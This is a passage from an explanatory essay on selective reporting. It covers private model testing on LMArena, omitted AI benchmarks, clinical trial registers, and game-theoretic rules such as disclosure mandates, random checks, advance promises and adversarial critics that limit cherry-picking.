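Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit how many versions each developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena did neither, but promised to state openly that developers may test several versions. It also promised that if more than ten models had been in testing at the same time, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* included that threshold of ten.

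Arena's rules had become stricter by April 2026. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive, regardless of how many versions the developer tried. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before the official release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. An undated version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Developers may still test several versions, withdraw them and keep the results private.

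New votes correct the upward error that comes from choosing the highest score, and they do so faster if the old votes no longer count. Suppose a model starts with 3,000 votes and a score 11 points too high. If Arena pools all the votes, the score is still 6.6 points too high after 2,000 new votes and about 1 point too high after 27,000. If Arena used only the new votes, the error would be zero on average from the start.

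New votes do not reveal N, the number of versions tested. Willison raised this objection to Arena's first public response, arguing that the unpublished scores would help people see how well a developer was building useful models. A developer that gets one strong model from two attempts seems more reliable than a developer that gets one from 27. For somebody who only wants to use the released model, the other 26 matter much less once that model has received enough new votes.

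### Benchmarks missing from a release

Developers usually announce a new model with a table of scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test problems. A developer can run more benchmarks than it reports. If one is missing from the table, a reader cannot tell whether the developer never ran it or withheld a result it disliked, as with Dye's silent manager.

A developer can also have a good reason to leave a benchmark out. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, in February 2026, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), an essay critical of claims about AI. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some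 of the reference solutions from memory. Because the company examined only problems that the model kept failing, the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark may have been lower.

OpenAI announced this omission and gave reasons that others could examine. A count of missing benchmarks would treat it the same as a test that a developer quietly dropped after a bad score, and so would overstate cherry-picking. A researcher also needs the missing scores to tell the two apart. In the antidepressant study, the evidence of bias was that 22 of the 23 missing trials had disappointing results.

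### How much of the advantage was real

About three-quarters of the older antidepressants' published effect remained after Turner and colleagues added the missing trials and used the planned outcomes, but none of the incubated funds' advantage lasted. Yet the drug companies were more selective. They published nearly all their successes and reported few of their failures as failures, while fund companies opened three-quarters of their funds to the public, including some poor ones.

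The difference arose because the drugs had a real effect, which hiding the worse trials could only exaggerate, while the funds had no lasting advantage over other funds. An investor who chose a fund for its early returns was relying on luck or on help that stopped when the fund opened. An evaluator who knows only how strongly results were selected can therefore infer little about how much of a result will last.

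Outsiders cannot yet do the same calculation for Meta's 27 versions. The more the versions differed in quality, as judged by Arena's voters, the larger the share of the winner's lead that was real rather than luck. Publishing the other 26 scores, with the number of votes behind each, would let outsiders estimate that share.

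## Rules that limit selective reporting

Developers on Arena's leaderboard can still withhold their private scores. Publishing every score is one of several remedies. A rule can change which results agents show, who chooses them, what the evaluator knows about N (the number of results that exist), or how the evaluator responds. It can also bring in a second agent who wants the evaluator to make the opposite decision.

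### Requiring more results, or particular ones

Most disclosure laws target failure to report, for example by requiring a restaurant to display its hygiene grade. In the urn experiment, such a law would force agents to fill all K places in the display. Agents who had ten or fifty balls filled nearly all the places anyway, so the law would have changed almost nothing.

A mandate could do more when an agent has one ball and one place. Farina and colleagues simulated this case using the behaviour they had observed. Without a mandate, the simulated informativeness was 0.32. With one, it stayed at 0.32 if evaluators responded to each grade as before, and rose to 0.34 if their average response to each grade became correct. The gain is small partly because a mandate would also bind the deception-averse agents, who make up 18% of the total in this case.

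Raising K helps more if the evaluator can use the extra results. In the experiment, raising K from one ball to three made guesses more than twice as informative when agents had ten balls, but no more informative when they had fifty.

If the evaluator has no time to read every result, the agent could report a summary of them all. With fifty draws from the urns, an evaluator who saw only the average grade would identify the agent's ability correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Farina and colleagues mention nutrition labels and bond ratings as examples of such summaries. But a summary loses detail, and somebody has to check that it covers all fifty results, because otherwise the agent could average only its ten best.

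The evaluator can also choose which item the agent reports, as when a recruiter asks about one particular job. As in the earlier examples, this works better than the agent's free choice when N is large but can work worse when N is small. An agent that knows the item in advance may also prepare for it and neglect the rest.

### Letting the evaluator choose what to check

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies an evaluator who can check only one item but may listen to the agent first. One of its examples can be restated as a hiring problem. A worker has had three jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly. The employer wants to hire anyone who did well in at least two, but has time to call only one former employer.

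| Rule | Wrongly hired | Wrongly refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker picks the job, employer hires if it went well | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Employer always checks the first job | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Employer draws one of the three jobs | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Worker must show that the first or second job went well | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Worker names two good jobs, employer draws one of them | 18.75% | 0% | 18.75% |

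*Shares of all applicants*

The last rule is the best. A worker with two or three good jobs can name two of them and always pass. A worker with only one good job must also name a bad one, and gets caught half the time. Checking a job at random without first asking the worker to name two does no better than a fixed check, because it sometimes lands on the one bad job of a worker who deserves the post.

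Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can make fewer errors here. Their proof compares a worker who did well only in jobs 1 and 2 with two impostors, one who did well only in job 1 and one only in job 2. If both impostors copy the worker's claim, the first looks the same as the worker when the employer checks job 1, and the second does when the employer checks job 2. Whatever the employer does, the error probabilities for these three people add up to at least 1. There are three such trios, and each impostor belongs to two of them. The smallest total that meets this minimum for every trio is 1.5 errors over the eight equally likely histories, or 18.75%.

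Letting the agent choose which score to show can produce fewer errors than checking one at random. Suppose there are two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the evaluator wants to accept if they add up to at least 1. If the evaluator asks for a claim and then checks a random score, the decision is wrong 25% of the time. If the evaluator lets the agent show either score and accepts when that score is at least 2/3, the decision is wrong only 17% of the time, and no rule does better. The evaluator gains from the agent's choice here because a very high score is good evidence about the total.

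Random checks can also influence which tasks an agent prepares for. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model an AI developer who trains a model to do well on an evaluator's tests, which cover only some of the skills that matter. They prove that no fixed, published set of tests that omits some skills can guarantee the best outcome for society.

Suppose that ten skills matter equally, the evaluator has tests for five of them, and the score on each skill is the square root of the share of effort the developer puts into it. If the evaluator announces a single test, the developer puts all its effort into that skill, and the average score over all ten is 0.10. If the evaluator will pick one of the five tests at random and the developer knows which five they are, the developer splits its effort evenly among those skills and the average is 0.22. If the developer thinks the test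 could be on any of the ten skills, it spreads its effort evenly over all of them and the average is 0.32, the highest possible. The developer then works on skills the evaluator cannot test, but only because it overestimates what the evaluator can test.

That advantage wears off as the developer sees more tests. In the repeated version of the model, Truong and colleagues start with a developer whose beliefs match what matters to society. They show that after m published draws from a universe of F tasks, the loss to society is at most

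4B × m / (m + F)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. Since the loss can never exceed B anyway, this guarantee is worth something only while m is less than a third of F. With 300 tasks and ten draws published each week, it runs out after ten weeks. Publishing one a week would make it last 100 weeks, but each week's score would then have about three times as much random error. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding tasks that cover newly discovered gaps, since drawing repeatedly from the same distribution eventually gives it away.

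### Registers of attempts

A public register reveals N, the number of trials run. A company enters each trial and names its main outcome before it has results. Readers can then count the unpublished trials and check whether an article reports a different main outcome from the one registered. With a complete register, even an agent that ran a single test can prove that it is hiding nothing, which it could not always do in the model by Dai and colleagues.

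*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

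Kaplan and Irvin also found direct signs that registration could matter. Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant positive effect on some heart-related measure other than the registered main outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those measures as the main outcome, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have looked successful, almost the same rate as in the earlier trials.

However, Kaplan and Irvin divided the trials at the date when registration began, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. They rule out some other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), so tougher comparisons do not explain the fall. Industry contributed to 23 of the 25 later trials, but if this had any effect, it should have made the results more favourable.

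Another possibility is that earlier trials measured things that are easier to improve, such as blood pressure. But in a rough check using the study's own list of trials, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among those whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke or heart attack. The possibility that the treatments themselves had become less promising is harder to dismiss. Approvals of new heart drugs declined from about 1998, and better routine care leaves less room for a new drug to help.

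Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years avoids the problem with dates. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* covers 1,070 randomised trials. Results were positive in 67% of the trials registered in advance and 73% of the others. The odds of a positive result were 0.77 times as high with registration (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.06), so the difference could be due to chance. The odds ratio for the heart trials is about 0.07. Teams that register may differ from teams that don't, but it seems unlikely that registration generally has an effect as large as the one in the heart trials.

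Registers can also reduce concealment without changing how many trials succeed. A 2007 US law required companies to post the results of many drug trials. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares neuropsychiatric drug trials that the law covered with earlier ones.

| | Before the law applied | After |
|---|---|---|
| Results posted on the register | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
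| Unsuccessful trials never published | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Unsuccessful trials published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The change in posting is clear, but the evidence for a change in publication comes from only six unsuccessful trials. Even at the old publication rate, there was about an 8% chance that all six would be published.

These companies were seeking approval from the regulator that enforces the law, so they had unusually good reason to comply. Compliance is much worse across all trials. The law requires results to be posted within a year of a trial's main completion date, but DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 40.9% of 4,209 trials due to report in 2018 and 2019 met that deadline.

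Many trials have no such deadline. In October 2020, thirty leading British universities had 1,468 trials on the US register that were past the one-year mark without posted results, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The US law covered only four of the universities' due trials. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that by July 2024 the register held more than 500,000 studies, most of them not covered by the law.

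Late registration is a further weakness, because researchers may already have begun to see how the trial is going. In the anaesthesia study, researchers had registered only 21% of trials before the trials began and another 25% afterwards.

A result posted on a register helps only if somebody compares it with the article. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, examined late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and early 2017 and found at least one discrepancy between the register and the article in 74% of them. That count does not separate minor slips from changes that make the drug look better, but it shows that journals were not routinely making the two agree.

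An incomplete register can also make evaluators too confident, because those who trust it will correct for too small an N.

### Promising a response in advance

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) prove in *Evidence Games* that, in a broad class of disclosure problems, an evaluator gains nothing by promising leniency to draw out bad news. The best rule the evaluator could commit to gives the same outcome as waiting for the evidence and responding sensibly.

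In the 2015 working paper, Hart and colleagues explain the result with the example of a professor negotiating a salary with a dean. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. If the dean makes no promise beforehand, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. The rest stay silent and get 50, the average worth of their group.

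To make professors reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to pay at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with no evidence, so separating the two groups would move at least one salary further from the right figure. The dean does best by paying both groups 50, which gives an average squared error of 150. Paying 60 for silence would be right for professors with no evidence, but the dean would then have to pay at least 60 for bad evidence too, which would raise the error to at least 225.

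The theorem assumes that every agent wants the highest possible reward and can reveal all its evidence. It also assumes that if one agent can imitate a second, and the second can imitate a third, then the first can imitate the third. Finally, it assumes that agents slightly prefer to tell the whole truth when doing so would not reduce their reward.

The theorem's conditions exclude much of the cherry-picking that evaluated agents do. For example, an agent with fifty results and room to report three cannot reveal everything. In the cherry-picking trap, where agents propose options that they value differently, a binding promise to refuse unchecked proposals did help the evaluator slightly.

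Promises can also help when agents want different things. Suppose that half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence now want a salary as close to 50 as possible, because a higher one brings duties they dislike. Without a promise, everyone stays silent and gets 45. If the dean promises 70 for silence and 30 for bad evidence, professors with bad evidence are just willing to reveal it, since both salaries are 20 away from 50. The average squared error falls from 225 to 50. The promise has to bind the dean, who would rather pay 60 for silence once only the professors without evidence stay silent.

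### Thresholds that anticipate who will apply

Hart and colleagues treat the agent's evidence as fixed. When agents decide whether to gather evidence at all, a rule announced in advance can change which agents take part. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Chen, Hossain and Chen model a regulator who approves a drug if its trial result would be sufficiently unlikely for a drug no better than existing ones. The company knows how good its drug is and decides whether to run a trial and how large to make it.

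Suppose a trial costs a company 10 and approval is worth 100. At a threshold of 5%, a drug no better than existing ones passes 5% of the time. The expected value of approval is then 5, less than the trial costs, so the company doesn't apply. It would break even at a threshold of 10%, which Chen and colleagues call the critical threshold. Below that, no company applies with such a drug, so a stricter threshold can only keep out good drugs.

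The critical threshold depends on how much approval is worth. If a trial costs 10 and approval would earn the company 1,000, the critical threshold is 1%, so at the usual 5% companies can expect to profit from testing a worthless drug. A drug for a rare disease might earn only 15. If it works well enough to pass 80% of the time at the 5% threshold, the company expects to earn 12 and runs the trial. At a 1% threshold, the drug would pass a trial of the same size about 56% of the time. The company would then expect to earn only 8.5, less than the trial costs, so it doesn't run the trial and patients never get the drug.

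The cost of trials also discourages companies from repeating them until one succeeds, because each attempt costs 10 for a 5% chance of gaining 100. But choosing among outcomes within one trial costs nothing extra, and a company that measured 20 independent outcomes would have a 64% chance that at least one passed. A threshold therefore works best alongside a register that fixes the main outcome in advance.

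### Correcting published results

Readers can sometimes correct for selective reporting afterwards, without the agents' cooperation. *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) estimates how much more likely some results are to be published than others. One of its methods compares published studies with systematic replications, which are published whatever their results. In experimental economics, it estimates that statistically significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

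Readers who know that ratio can find the true effect that would put half of all published estimates below the one they see. With a ratio of 30, the correction is as follows.

| Published estimate, in standard errors | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 4.0 | 4.0 |

An estimate that only just reached significance (about 1.96) shrinks almost to zero, while a very strong one hardly changes because it would probably have been published under any rule.

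The correction needs many studies that went through the same selection, so it works better for a scientific field than for a single job applicant. It also assumes that estimates followed a bell curve before journals selected among them, which doesn't hold if researchers tried several analyses and kept the best.

### Adding an agent who wants the opposite

Courts rely on each side to bring up what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when this works. A sophisticated evaluator who knows what the agent wants and what it could have shown may not need a second agent, because the evaluator can assume that anything withheld is unfavourable. An unsophisticated evaluator gains more from a second agent, but only if the agents' interests are sufficiently opposed.

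The urn example illustrates both the benefit and its limit. Suppose an agent reports its best results, and a critic with access to the same results reports the worst.

| | Agent alone | Agent and critic |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness, ten results | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Informativeness, fifty results | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Average face-value rating, ten results | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The critic removes the average bias even if the evaluator takes everything at face value. An A and a D cancel out, as they should here because the urns are symmetrical. But with fifty results, nearly every agent has both an A and a D, so seeing one of each tells the evaluator almost nothing, and a critic who can show only one result can't replace a larger K.

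Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that competition between agents can reveal the truth even when no agent can prove all of it. It may be enough that a rival can refute any false claim an agent makes. The evaluator can then simply believe a claim unless someone refutes it. For instance, if an agent falsely claims to have passed every test, a rival can refute this by showing a single fail. A claim about the average of fifty results is much harder to refute, because no single result contradicts it.

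The rivals also have to know the facts and disagree about the decision. Two companies that sell similar drugs compete for patients, but neither gains by revealing that the whole class works poorly.

### When a ban leaves less evidence

The rules so far mostly treat the agent's evidence as fixed, but a rule against selection can lead agents to gather less of it. Di Tillio and colleagues show in their 2018 draft that an evaluator who can forbid selection may prefer not to.

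In the earlier example with normally distributed luck, the evaluator accepts 5% of bad agents, and good agents pass 26% of the time on one random score and 45% on the best of ten. Suppose that half of all agents are good, that no agent knows whether it is good, and that acceptance is worth 100. Setting up a study costs 20, and up to ten scores are then free.

- If the evaluator insists on one score chosen at random, an agent has a 15.5% chance of acceptance, worth 15.5. It stays away, and the evaluator gets no evidence.
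- If the agent may pick its best score, the chance is 25%. The agent applies, and the evaluator gets a score that is more informative than a random one.

This argument depends on how luck is distributed. If luck were exponential, selection would slightly lower a good agent's chances and so would not attract more applicants. The argument also assumes that the evaluator reads only one score. An evaluator who read all ten would accept nearly all good agents, which would make applying even more attractive than under selection. The example is therefore a reason not to force agents to show a random result, but it doesn't count against full reporting.

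Full reporting can also backfire if agents may choose whether to be tested, as Matthews and Postlewaite argued in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). Suppose ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a test reveals it exactly at a cost of 0.05, and agents do not know their own ability beforehand.

1. If the law makes every tested agent publish its score, an untested agent is rated 0.5. A test would also give it 0.5 on average, minus the cost, so nobody takes one.
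2. Without the law, suppose that the evaluator still rated silence at 0.5. An agent could take the test in secret and show only a score above 0.5, which would give it 0.575 on average after paying the cost. Every agent would therefore take the test.
3. The evaluator would then know that silent agents were hiding low scores, and unravelling would lead them to reveal everything.

In this example, a law against concealment results in no evidence, while allowing concealment produces a complete record. This result depends on people drawing the right conclusion when results are withheld, which they did not always do in the laboratory. A law can avoid the problem by requiring the test as well as the disclosure. Drug regulators already do this when they refuse to approve a drug without trials, but a law that only requires a company to disclose the trials it chooses to run after approval gives it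 a reason not to run them.
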